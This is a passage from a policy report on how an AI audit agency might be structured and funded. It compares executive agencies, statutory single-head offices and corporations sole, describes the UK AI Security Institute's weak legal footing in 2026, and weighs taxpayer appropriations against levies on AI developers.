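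The MHRA also has a "unitary board", with a chair and non-executive members whom the minister appoints. Despite its name, the board only advises. It questions the chief executive and helps develop strategy, but the chief executive makes the final decision and normally follows its advice. If the chief executive rejects one of the board's proposals as improper or wasteful, for example, he or she gives written reasons to the board and the permanent secretary.

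#### How much the agency's autonomy is worth

The framework agreement describes the MHRA as an independent regulator with "operational autonomy in its regulatory decisions". But the agreement is between two parts of the same department and conveys no legal powers. If the secretary of state thinks the agency is failing, ministers can tell it what to do. If it does not comply, the secretary of state can bring in another body to help carry out its functions.

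Ministers still have a good reason not to overrule the scientists, because a health secretary who did so on a drug would personally be blamed if it harmed patients. This restraint may be weaker for AI audits, because the public understands a dangerous medicine better than a flaw in a developer's security, and the damage may be much harder to trace to one decision.

Confidentiality is another problem, because the department has a right of access to all the MHRA's records and staff "for any purpose". An AI audit agency would hold details of unreleased models and of security weaknesses that developers had not yet fixed. Under the same terms, officials could read a developer's details while trying to persuade it to build a data centre in Britain. Parliament could restrict access by law, and a government that chose this form for AI audits would probably have to ask it to do so, because developers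 would otherwise hand over as little as they could.

The MHRA gets most of its money from fees, but the secretary of state proposes any change to the statutory ones, which needs the Treasury's consent and parliament's approval. Until 2022 the agency also had a separate trading fund, which the government ended by order. The agency's income and spending are now part of the department's accounts. It is still an executive agency, which shows how much closer an agency can move to its ministry without changing its legal form.

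The department set up the agency administratively, so it could also close the agency without an act of parliament. The department would pass the agency's assets and liabilities to a successor or take them back, and the secretary of state would still have to license medicines.

Gash and colleagues proposed that a public body's form should follow from its function, and they reserved executive agencies for carrying out government policy. Bodies with discretion over inspection and enforcement would have their own boards, and independent watchdogs would be further still from ministers, with parliament approving the appointments. An AI audit agency would belong in one of those two groups rather than among the executive agencies, and so, arguably, would the MHRA. The MHRA's framework agreement justifies its executive agency status as a balance between scientific independence and ministerial oversight,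 but the department and the agency wrote that justification themselves.

### A single-head statutory agency: Canada's Superintendent of Financial Institutions

Canada puts one person in charge of supervising its banks. The Government of Canada's *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions Act* (1985) sets up an office to supervise banks, insurers, trust companies and pension plans, and explicitly gives the powers to the Superintendent. Deputies act on the Superintendent's instructions, and staff can use the Superintendent's powers within any limits the Superintendent sets.

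There is no governing board. The Superintendent chairs a committee that includes the governor of the central bank and the finance ministry's top official, but the committee is for consulting and sharing information, and it cannot overrule the Superintendent.

The Superintendent used to check mainly whether institutions were financially sound and obeyed the law. Since a 2023 amendment, the office must also check whether their internal rules protect them well enough from security threats such as foreign interference. An AI auditor would do much the same when checking whether a developer could stop a foreign government from stealing its models.

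#### Appointment and removal

The federal cabinet appoints the Superintendent for seven years, which is longer than a Canadian parliament can last. The post has removal protection, meaning that the cabinet can dismiss the Superintendent only "for cause", but the Act does not list what counts as a cause. If the cabinet dismisses a Superintendent, it must put the order and the related documents before both houses of parliament within 15 sitting days. Parliament would learn the reasons but could not use this procedure to stop the dismissal.

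The protection has two weak points. First, the cabinet can reappoint a Superintendent, so one who wants another seven years has a reason to avoid annoying ministers as the first term ends. Second, when the post is vacant, the cabinet can appoint a temporary replacement with full powers for up to six months, and can then renew the appointment. This sensibly keeps the office working when the only person with any powers leaves. But a government that disliked strong supervisors could, at least on paper, rely on a series of temporary ones, each at most six months from losing the job.

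#### The finance minister's role

The finance minister "presides" over the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions and is responsible for it. The Superintendent reports to the minister on how the banking and insurance laws are working. *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions*, a legal commentary, contrasts this arrangement with the earlier Inspector General of Banks. It describes the present office as part of the government and not independent of it, which makes the government expressly responsible for supervising the sector.

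No clause in the Act forbids the minister to give instructions about a particular bank. The bank's case is protected because parliament gave the power to impose penalties to the Superintendent. A minister who wanted a penalty dropped would have to persuade the Superintendent, or find grounds to dismiss the Superintendent and explain them to parliament. The MHRA's powers, by contrast, belong to the secretary of state.

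#### Who pays and who can sue

The supervised firms pay for the office. By the end of December each year, the Superintendent works out what it cost to supervise banks, insurers and similar firms in the previous financial year. The Superintendent then divides the bill among them under rules the cabinet sets. The amount is final, and the government can recover it in court as a debt, so a bank cannot cut the office's funding by refusing to pay. Pension plans pay under a similar system.

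Formally, the finance minister spends this money on the office's behalf. The minister can also advance public money before the firms have paid, up to C$100 million beyond the office's income unless parliament sets another limit.

The Superintendent hires staff under the ordinary law for public servants but can set their terms of employment, which are normally set by the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee. The same power would be valuable to an agency that has to compete with AI companies for engineers.

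A bank cannot claim damages from the government, the minister, the Superintendent or the staff for anything they did in good faith. If the Superintendent penalises it for a serious violation, the bank can appeal to the Federal Court within 30 days. The court can confirm, change or cancel the decision, and can hear the case in private to protect confidential information. An AI audit agency would want private hearings too, because a developer could hardly challenge a finding about a security flaw without describing the flaw in court.

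The largest penalty for a company under the Act is C$500,000, which is trivial for a big bank, so the Superintendent's power to require corrective measures probably matters much more.

Parliament created the office by law, so only parliament can abolish it. A government with a solid majority could still have it abolished, but it would have to defend the decision in public.

### The corporation sole

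Canada's Act gives the Superintendent powers but does not make the office a legal person. In a corporation sole, the office is a legal person distinct from whoever holds it. It can own property, sign contracts, employ people and go to court in its own name, and all of this continues when the holder changes. English lawyers developed the form for the church, so that a parish's land would pass to the next parson rather than to the last one's heirs.

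The UK's Information Commissioner was a corporation sole until September 2026, and the Children's Commissioner for England, who promotes and protects children's rights, still is. The Children Act 2004 makes the Commissioner a corporation sole, outside the Crown, so the Commissioner is the legal party to the office's contracts. The Act also lets the Commissioner appoint staff. The secretary of state appoints the Commissioner and can dismiss one who is unfit for the job or whose behaviour is incompatible with it.

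Legal personality would be useful to an AI auditor mainly in court. Suppose a developer challenges a finding that its security is inadequate. If an executive agency made the finding, the developer sues the minister, who may settle if the case does not seem worth fighting. If the auditor is a corporation sole, the developer sues the auditor, who can defend the finding even when the minister would prefer to give in. The auditor would need a large enough legal budget to face frontier AI developers, which can afford very good lawyers.

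Making an auditor a corporation sole guarantees less independence from the minister than the legal separation suggests. Many British secretaries of state are corporations sole simply so that contracts and property survive a cabinet reshuffle. Parliament could create such an auditor and still let the minister dismiss them at will. That auditor would be easier to pressure than Canada's Superintendent, who has no separate legal personality but has a seven-year term and protection against removal.

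### The forms compared

| | Ministry unit (EU AI Office) | Executive agency (MHRA) | Single-head statutory agency (Canada's Superintendent) | Corporation sole (Children's Commissioner for England) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where its powers come from | The law gives them to the Commission, which acts through the Office | The law gives them to the secretary of state, and agency officials use them | The law gives them to the Superintendent | The law gives them to the office, which is a legal person |
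| Who appoints the head | The Commission, as for its other officials | The permanent secretary, after consulting the minister and the chair | The federal cabinet, for seven years | The secretary of state |
| Who employs the staff | The Commission | The department | The government, on terms that the Superintendent sets | The Commissioner |
| Whom a company can sue | The Commission | The secretary of state | Nobody for damages over acts in good faith; the Federal Court hears appeals against serious penalties | The Commissioner |
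| What it takes to abolish it | A Commission decision, though the powers stay with the Commission | A decision by the government, though the duties stay with the secretary of state | An act of parliament | An act of parliament |

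## How does the agency answer to ministers and parliament?

If an AI audit agency missed a dangerous fault in a model, parliament would want an explanation from the minister as well as from the agency. Under the convention of ministerial accountability, a minister answers to parliament for what the department and its agencies do. The minister has to tell parliament what happened, make sure the problem is fixed and, in a serious enough case, resign. Ministers aren't expected to know what each auditor does, but they answer for the agency because voters can remove a government and not an auditor.

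Ministers who will take the blame for an agency's mistakes claim some power over its work. The claim is partly fair, since parliament can hardly hold them responsible for decisions they could not influence. Ministers and agency heads usually try to leave policy to the minister and operations to the head, but this division tends to break down when something goes badly wrong.

The Prison Service in England and Wales was an executive agency under a single director-general, Derek Lewis, when three prisoners escaped from Parkhurst prison in January 1995. That October, after a critical report on prison security, the home secretary, Michael Howard, dismissed Lewis and told parliament that Lewis had been responsible for operations. Lewis said that Howard had interfered in operations all along, and the Home Office later settled Lewis's claim for compensation. If Lewis was right, Howard disclaimed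 responsibility for operations he had helped to manage.

### How ministers steer an agency

Ministers can influence an agency in several ways, most of which fall well short of giving an order. The most basic is the framework document, such as the MHRA's agreement with its department. Small clauses in such an agreement can matter a lot, including how early the minister sees the agency's reports. If an AI audit agency had to show the minister each report two days before publication, the minister could prepare an answer for parliament. With a month's notice, the minister could also try to persuade the agency's head to change the report.

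A minister who wants new priorities can set them without changing that agreement by writing a statement of expectations, a public letter about what the government would like the agency to do. Uhrig recommended such letters for Australia's statutory authorities and wanted each authority to publish a reply explaining how it would respond. The letters can put pressure on an agency even if they don't mention any company. An auditor who has read that the government expects support for a growing AI industry may hesitate to make a harsh finding. Still, a public letter is much better than a private phone call because parliament can read it and object.

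Annual targets, which put numbers on these expectations, suit an agency that issues driving licences better than one that audits AI developers. A target of 12 completed audits a year would reward the agency for asking easy questions, and a target for serious faults found would reward exaggeration. A deadline for publishing each report would be safer, because the agency could meet it whatever the auditors had found.

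A general direction is an order about a whole class of cases. Australia's Civil Aviation Act lets the minister give written directions to CASA, the aviation safety regulator, but those about its regulatory work can only be general. A minister might similarly order AI auditors to look first at how well developers protect their models from theft. The distinction between general and individual orders works well when an agency oversees thousands of pilots, but less well for frontier AI developers, because there are so few of them. A "general" direction about foreign companies that train models above a certain size might apply to only one company.

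A direction in an individual case is an instruction from the minister to the agency about a named company. Some of these directions are defensible, even though they sound improper. Under Britain's Enterprise Act 2002, a minister can intervene in a merger on grounds such as the stability of the financial system, and must do so by public notice. A minister might have an equally good reason to delay an audit report that describes a security flaw until the developer has fixed the flaw. If the law lists the permitted grounds and requires the minister to publish the direction, parliament can judge whether the reason was genuine.

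Parliament can also question the agency itself, usually through a committee, which can ask the agency's head for documents and question them at a public hearing. However, under government guidance known as the Osmotherly rules, British civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers and under their directions. So the head of a ministry unit who thinks the minister has made a serious mistake is not free to say so at a hearing. A statutory office-holder has more freedom, because the decisions under discussion are their own.

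### Sweden keeps ministers out of individual cases

In many countries, ministers can instruct officials about individual cases. German ministries normally supervise both the legality and the merits of their agencies' decisions, so they can order a different result. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security, has a single president and comes under the interior ministry. Security researchers have long objected to the ministry's oversight because the ministry is also responsible for police and intelligence services that may want to exploit the flaws the agency ought to report.

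Under Sweden's constitution, neither the government, parliament nor any other public authority may determine how an agency decides a particular case, if the case concerns the agency's use of public power over a person, company or municipality, or its application of the law. This rule is in chapter 12, article 2 of the Instrument of Government.

The government still has considerable control over the agency as a whole. It writes the ordinance that sets out the agency's tasks, sends it a yearly letter about funding and goals, and appoints its director-general. Ministers make these decisions jointly, so a single minister has no formal power to give an agency orders. In the many Swedish agencies without a board, the director-general answers to the government for all of the agency's work. Some of these agencies have an advisory council, but it makes no decisions. If a minister pressures an agency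 over a particular case, parliament's Committee on the Constitution can investigate the minister.

The Swedish rule would clearly cover a decision to fine an AI developer. It might not cover a scientific report that a body with no legal powers published about the same developer's model, because publishing research is arguably not a use of public power. A country that copied the rule for AI audits would do well to mention findings and their publication explicitly.

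The rule also does little to protect the director-general from removal. The government cannot change a decision, but it can replace the person who will make the next one. In 2018 the Swedish government removed Ann-Marie Begler as head of the Social Insurance Agency. The minister responsible, Annika Strandhäll, faced a vote of no confidence over the removal the following year and survived.

Keeping ministers at a distance can also go wrong in an emergency. Sweden's Corona Commission, which reviewed the country's response to COVID-19, concluded in 2022 that the government had relied too heavily on the Public Health Agency, whose assessments were ultimately the responsibility of one person, its director-general. The commission thought this unsatisfactory in a serious crisis. The constitution did not require such deference, since ministers were free to set general policy on the pandemic. But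 ministers who get used to leaving cases to an expert may start leaving policy to the expert too, especially on a subject as technical as AI.

### The UK AI Security Institute, a unit with no statute

The UK's AI Security Institute has no Swedish-style protection. It began in 2023 as a government taskforce, became an institute at that year's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and then worked as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). No act of parliament created it, so no law gives its director a fixed term or its testers a right to examine a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stresses that the Institute is not a regulator. It relies on voluntary cooperation, which guarantees neither access to unreleased models nor any action when the Institute and a company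 disagree about a model's safety.

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and divided its work among other departments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the AI Security Institute was to move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government. Burnham did not need a vote in parliament for this. The change was so quick that the Institute's website still described it as a directorate of DSIT in October.

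Some of the people closest to the Institute disliked the reorganisation. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the Institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste time. But the Institute now belonged to the prime minister's department, and the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, worked partly from there and attended cabinet.

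The move also made it less clear which MPs should scrutinise the Institute. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wrote *Guardrails for growth*, exists to scrutinise the department of the same name. The Institute does not belong to that department, but the committee questioned it anyway. The agenda in the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists the Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, for a hearing on 13 October, on the same panel as the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary and a senior official from the business department. MPs first heard from former employees of AI companies and then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. This was serious scrutiny, but under the Osmotherly rules an official in de Zoete's position speaks for ministers, even when MPs want the Institute's own view.

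### Two directors, a chair and no board

De Zoete was new to the job. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) announced his appointment in August, along with Nate Burnikell's as chief strategy officer. De Zoete had founded a technology company, advised the government on AI for years and helped set up the Institute. Burnikell had been there from the start, first as head of safety in the original taskforce and later as a leader of the Institute's research unit, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. The Institute now describes both men as its directors.

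The Institute had three directors in less than three years. The founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted to a senior AI post in DSIT, and Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that his replacement would be Adam Beaumont, who came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Ilott's promotion shows how easily a ministry can move the head of one of its own teams.

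The Institute also has a chair and a vice-chair, but no governing board. It answers to ministers, although the titles might lead an outsider to think that a board supervises the directors. Hogarth, a technology investor, is the chair. Jade Leung became vice-chair in the autumn, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) describes her new work as strategic advice. A chair of this kind can still be useful. Hogarth had no power to stop the July reorganisation, but he could criticise it in public, which a serving civil servant could not properly have done.

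Leung's previous jobs probably gave her more influence than the new title does. She was the Institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time, so the prime minister could learn about a worrying test result from someone who helped run the testing. She gave up both posts at the end of September for personal reasons, and the government said it would appoint another adviser in due course. An agency that relies on one person for access to the prime minister can lose that access when the person leaves.

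### The letter of 29 November 2026

Two months later, the Institute still had no trouble reaching the prime minister. On Sunday 29 November, its directors sent Burnham a four-page warning (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day he appeared for the first time before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other parliamentary committees. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked how the government would deal with AI systems that advance faster than people can make them safe. Byrne published the transcript that evening in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

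Burnham told the committee that the letter had arrived the day before and read out two passages. In the first, the directors wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They did not know how far this would go, or whether AI could eventually build better AI with no human involvement. In the second, they wrote that they remained "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

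Burnham then set out four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Under these principles, humans must stay in control, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He suggested that the experts might work inside the AI companies.

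The government turned the technical team's letter into national policy within a day, which is rare. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and the government is offering its testing expertise to AI companies and other countries.

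It is harder to tell how much the letter changed Burnham's mind. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter's date, and he told MPs he had taken considerable advice before the hearing. He also said his intervention had come from conversations with the companies and other leaders as well as from the Institute. The letter may have persuaded him, or it may have given official support to a speech he already planned.

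Burnham also decided to publish the letter. His office says he asked the Institute to release it, whereas officials' advice to ministers normally stays private. The letter appeared in full that afternoon, so journalists could read the parts he had not chosen. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* highlighted a warning that appears in neither of his two passages. The directors had written that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. If Burnham had published only his two passages, nobody outside the government could have judged whether he had chosen them fairly.

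The passages he read out were also easy for a prime minister to accept, because they concerned AI development in general and supported his plans for the G20. A finding that a particular company had misled the government would be much harder to accept if it came just as the company was deciding whether to build a data centre in Britain.

### How much depends on a willing minister?

Burnham's interest in AI was fairly recent. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he told the Liaison Committee he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister who would attend cabinet, and was now extremely relieved that he had. If nobody had persuaded him in July, he might have ignored the Institute's letter in November. The Institute would have had no legal right to publish it.

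The Institute also needs ministers' help to keep its access to AI models. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* attributes this to a Politico report with two anonymous sources, one a senior American official. The Institute confirmed in a letter that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

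On 12 October, Narayan announced that the Institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had spent weeks working with Washington and the companies to retain its access. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* says the White House reversed a ban after lobbying by the minister. That may be an overstatement, because The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. Narayan did not list every model the Institute was testing. He also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology could not count on any arrangement being permanent.

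This episode is the best argument for keeping such a body close to ministers. An independent agency's head could have complained to the White House, but a cabinet-level minister had far more to bargain with. A British law giving the Institute a right of access would have helped more against a reluctant company than against the American government, which has more power over American companies than Britain does. The Institute has also been well funded despite its weak legal status, with a budget that WSOC-TV puts at about eight times that of its American counterpart. But all of this support came from ministers who wanted the Institute to succeed, and they could easily withdraw it.

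### What happened to the plan for a statute

The British government once intended to give the Institute a firmer legal basis. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a planned bill would make AI companies' voluntary agreements binding and turn the Institute into an arm's-length body. Two years later, the Institute was still a ministry unit, and *Guardrails for growth* found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

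After the Hugging Face incident, MPs tried to find out what the government now intended. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether he was considering statutory requirements. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she gave him two weeks to reply and said she would publish his answer. Byrne wrote separately about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied to Byrne promptly and courteously but made no commitments. He said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and enclosed an article he had written for the Times.

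Byrne's committee has since proposed a different plan. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new statutory regulator, separate from the Institute. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to parliament. The Institute would supply the technical evidence. The regulator would enforce the rules, and could demand independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause risky training and stop a company from releasing a model. Burnham's four principles also include independent checks, but his office's statement of 30 November did not promise a bill creating such a regulator. The legislation it promised, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, mainly protects essential services from attack.

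If the two jobs were separated, companies might speak more openly to scientists who could not fine them, and ministers would keep expert advice close at hand. But the regulator would depend heavily on the Institute's evidence. If the Institute remained a ministry unit, a minister could delay test results that the regulator needed for a case, even without the power to order the case dropped. The bill would have to give the regulator either a right to those results or the money to run its own tests.

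## Should taxpayers or AI developers pay for it?

A regulator that runs its own tests needs engineers and a lot of computing power every year, whether or not AI is in the news. The money can come from taxpayers, through an appropriation, or from developers, through a levy. A legislature may cut an appropriation for reasons unrelated to AI, while an agency funded by a levy may hesitate to upset the companies that fund it.

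### What taxpayers pay now

Taxpayers already fund the British and American testing bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported funding of £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, CAISI, gets about $10 million a year, roughly what Congress set aside for CAISI's predecessor in March 2024, when the leading models were far less capable than today's.

The gap is about to widen. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the British government announced an additional £120 million (about $160 million) for the Institute on 24 October 2026, four days before the annual budget. It also promised £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The Straits Times doesn't give the period that the £120 million covers. If the Institute has to spend it within a year, its budget will almost triple. If the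 money is spread over four years, the budget will rise by a bit less than half.

The announcement came two days after governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Officials must have planned the increase before then, but months of incidents had made it easy to justify. Appropriations tend to follow public alarm, which fades. An agency that hires 60 auditors after a frightening year may have to lay some off after a quiet one, even though developers will have spent that year training more capable models.

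In the United States, some members of Congress want to increase CAISSI's funding tenfold. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a discussion draft from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The draft would establish the centre in law and authorise $100 million a year in funding from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2029. The sponsors did not say whether or when they would introduce the bill.

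Even if Congress passed the authorisation, the centre might not get the money. An authorisation only permits spending up to a certain amount. Congress then has to appropriate the money separately, and it can appropriate far less. For example, a 2022 law authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation for fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion.

There is a good democratic argument for funding the agency through appropriations. Everyone benefits if auditors catch a dangerous fault, so it is reasonable for everyone to pay, and voters can remove the politicians who decide how much. The agency also doesn't depend on money from the companies it audits. But it has to compete with hospitals and schools for funding, so a developer that dislikes audits can lobby against the agency's budget by arguing that the money would do more good elsewhere, without having to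 persuade anyone that audits are a bad idea.

Yearly appropriations can also stop altogether. From 1 October to 12 November 2025, American politicians could not agree on a budget, and the federal government sent hundreds of thousands of employees home. If a shutdown like that began while auditors were examining a new model, the developer could release the model before they came back.

### Charging developers for the cost of oversight

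Under a levy, an agency normally charges companies only what it costs to oversee them, a principle called cost recovery. Developers create the risk and earn the money, so a taxpayer who has never used a chatbot has little reason to pay for checking one. Developers will pass some of the cost on to their customers. Supporters of levies see this as an advantage because the price of an AI product then includes the cost of making sure it is safe.

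The Australian government distinguishes between a fee, which a company pays for a service it receives, and a levy, which a group of companies pays for work that concerns them all. An AI audit agency would do both kinds of work. It could charge a developer a fee for auditing the developer's latest model, but it could not fairly charge any one company for research into better testing methods or for monitoring developers that turn out to have done nothing wrong.

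The law also has to define which of the agency's costs developers must cover. An auditor's salary clearly counts, but the rent, the legal department and a computing cluster that sits idle for half the year are more debatable. A narrow definition leaves taxpayers to cover the rest, while under a broad one the companies will complain, sometimes rightly, that they are paying for waste.

When the agency bills developers also matters. Canada's Superintendent of Financial Institutions bills for the previous year's actual costs, so there is no surplus, but the office has to borrow money in the meantime. An agency that bills in advance has to estimate its costs and will usually collect too much or too little. It can refund a surplus, deduct it from next year's bills or keep it as a reserve. Refunds are fairest to the companies, but an AI audit agency with no reserve would struggle to defend itself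 against an unexpected lawsuit from a large developer. An agency that could keep every surplus would have a reason to overestimate its costs, so the law should limit the reserve.

### Revenue, computing power or hours of audit

The cost then has to be divided among the companies, in proportion to something that the law calls the base.

Revenue is a poor measure of how much auditing a company needs, though it is the most convenient base for a levy because companies already report it and accountants check it. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so a levy on the whole group's revenue would charge it for a business that has little to do with frontier models. A levy on AI revenue alone would encourage companies to understate that revenue. If a company sells an AI assistant and office software for one price, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the price is for the AI. A new developer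 that trains a very capable model but hasn't yet sold anything would pay nothing under either levy.

Computing power is a better guide than revenue to how much testing a developer's models need. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year, but one uses five times as much computing power to train its models. That developer's models probably need more testing, and a levy on computing power would make it pay more. But the levy would also give developers a reason to understate how much computing power they use, which auditors need to know. And as training methods improve, a developer can build an equally capable model with less computing power, so its bill would fall while the risk stayed the same.

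Charging developers by the audit hour matches the agency's costs best and rewards companies that keep good records. But it could discourage thorough work. If auditors find something suspicious in a developer's network records and stay another week, the developer can accuse them of padding the bill, so a cautious audit manager might send them home. Hourly billing is therefore much better suited to predictable work, such as checking a company's routine paperwork, than to investigations.

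Companies will ask for a cap, whatever the base. A cap on the agency's total budget lets the legislature control its growth, but it can leave the agency short of money after a serious incident. A cap on each company's payment protects that company, but somebody else has to make up the difference.

### Five developers and a $100 million agency

A simple example shows how a levy on revenue would work in such a small industry. All the numbers here are invented. Five developers, A to E, have a combined revenue of $100 billion and share the cost of an agency that spends $100 million a year. If $B$ is the agency's budget and $R_i$ is the revenue of developer $i$, that developer pays

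$$f_i = B \times \frac{R_i}{\sum_j R_j}.$$

Dividing both sides by $R_i$ shows that every developer pays the same percentage of its revenue, here 0.1%. The table also gives the bills under a mixed formula, in which the developers split half the cost equally and the other half in proportion to revenue.

| Developer | Revenue | Levy by revenue | Levy by revenue if A leaves | Levy under the mixed formula | Mixed levy as a share of revenue |
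|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $50 million | none | $35 million | 0.07% |
| B | $25 billion | $25 million | $50 million | $22.5 million | 0.09% |
| C | $15 billion | $15 million | $30 million | $17.5 million | 0.12% |
| D | $8 billion | $8 million | $16 million | $14 million | 0.18% |
| E | $2 billion | $2 million | $4 million | $11 million | 0.55% |

A levy of 0.1% of revenue would not hurt any of these companies. The agency would be much more vulnerable, because it would depend on A for half its money. A smaller budget would not help, since A would still pay half.

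A might go bankrupt, stop training frontier models or withdraw from the country. If the agency still needed $100 million, the other four would have to pay twice as much, or 0.2% of their revenue. They could afford it, but they would be angry about an increase they had done nothing to deserve. If the law fixed the rate at 0.1% instead, the agency would lose half its budget. With a cap of 0.15%, it would collect $75 million and have to find the other $25 million elsewhere. If E left instead of A, A's bill would rise by only about $1 million.

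The mixed formula reduces the agency's dependence on A from 50% to 35%, but it does so by charging E more than five times as much as before, which could discourage new companies from entering the industry. No formula avoids this conflict when there are only five payers of very different sizes.

### When a levy counts as a tax

Companies that object to a levy often argue in court that it is really a tax, which the agency had no right to impose. A common test is whether the company gets a specific service in return, which would make the payment a fee. A compulsory payment for a public purpose looks more like a tax, especially if the government collects more than the service costs.

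In Britain, only parliament can impose a tax. After the First World War, the government's Food Controller charged dairies two pence a gallon for permission to buy milk in certain counties. Wilts United Dairies agreed to the charge and then refused to pay. In 1921 the Court of Appeal sided with the dairy, because parliament had never clearly given the Controller the power to raise money.

The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in 1974, in a case about yearly fees that the Federal Communications Commission charged cable television companies to recover the cost of regulating them. The court held that under the general law on fees, an agency could charge a company for the value the company received but not for benefits to the public. On that reasoning, an American agency could not rely on the general law to bill developers for the full cost of AI audits, because the public gets much of the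 benefit.

Congress can solve the problem by passing a specific law. In 1986 it told the Department of Transportation to charge pipeline operators for its safety programme. A pipeline company objected that Congress had handed over its power to tax. In 1989 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the charge, ruling that even if it was a tax, Congress had given the department enough guidance, including a limit on the total of 105% of what Congress had appropriated for the programme. The court went further in a 2025 case about telephone subsidies, holding that such a law does not need a ceiling in dollars.

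A government can usually still impose a levy that is classed as a tax, but it has to follow a different procedure. In Australia, for instance, parliament has to put a tax in a separate act from the rules about how the agency works. A government that wants developers to pay for audits should settle whether the levy is a tax before it starts charging them, since a large developer would have the money and the motive to challenge any mistake in court.

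### The EU's fee for supervising online platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for their own supervision. Each year the European Commission estimates its costs and divides them among the services according to their average monthly users in the EU. No company has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year.

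The cap is based on profit, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta complained that this was unfair to profitable companies. Meta had an interest in saying so, but the complaint is reasonable. A similar cap would work even worse for AI audits, because several leading AI developers have lost money for years while training the kind of models that most need an audit.

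Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, for 2023, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set those fees. The Commission had explained its method of counting users only in those decisions. The court held that the method was so important that the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the Council can block.

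The companies did not get their money back immediately because the court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after its judgment became final, which gave the Commission time to correct the procedure. The Commission called the problem purely formal and said it would adopt the delegated act and then issue new decisions. It had a point, because the judgment did not question whether platforms should pay for supervision. Still, setting out the fee formula in the wrong legal document put a whole year's fees in doubt. An agency with no other income might have had to stop hiring until the case ended.

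The EU's AI Act contains no such fee for companies that provide general-purpose models, so the EU budget pays for the AI Office.

### New York sends the bill to developers

New York has decided that developers should pay. The version of its RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the Act, a new office reports to the head of the state's Department of Financial Services.

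Only "large frontier developers" pay. These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must also report serious safety incidents to the office, but the large companies pay for handling those reports.

The Act requires the department to charge large developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the law, including indirect costs, but does not specify what the shares must be proportional to. In the invented example, developer E would pay $2 million if the department split $100 million in proportion to revenue and $20 million if it split the sum equally. The Act also sets no cap and has no rule about surpluses.

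The Act does not make entirely clear whose costs developers must cover. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a law firm's analysis, interprets the clause as covering the new office's operating expenses. The Act's wording could be broader, since it covers the cost of "administering the obligations" in the law. The state's attorney general, who can sue developers for penalties under the Act, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The department would probably struggle to charge developers for the lawyers who sue them, but a clearer clause would have prevented the argument.

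#### How the department might divide the cost

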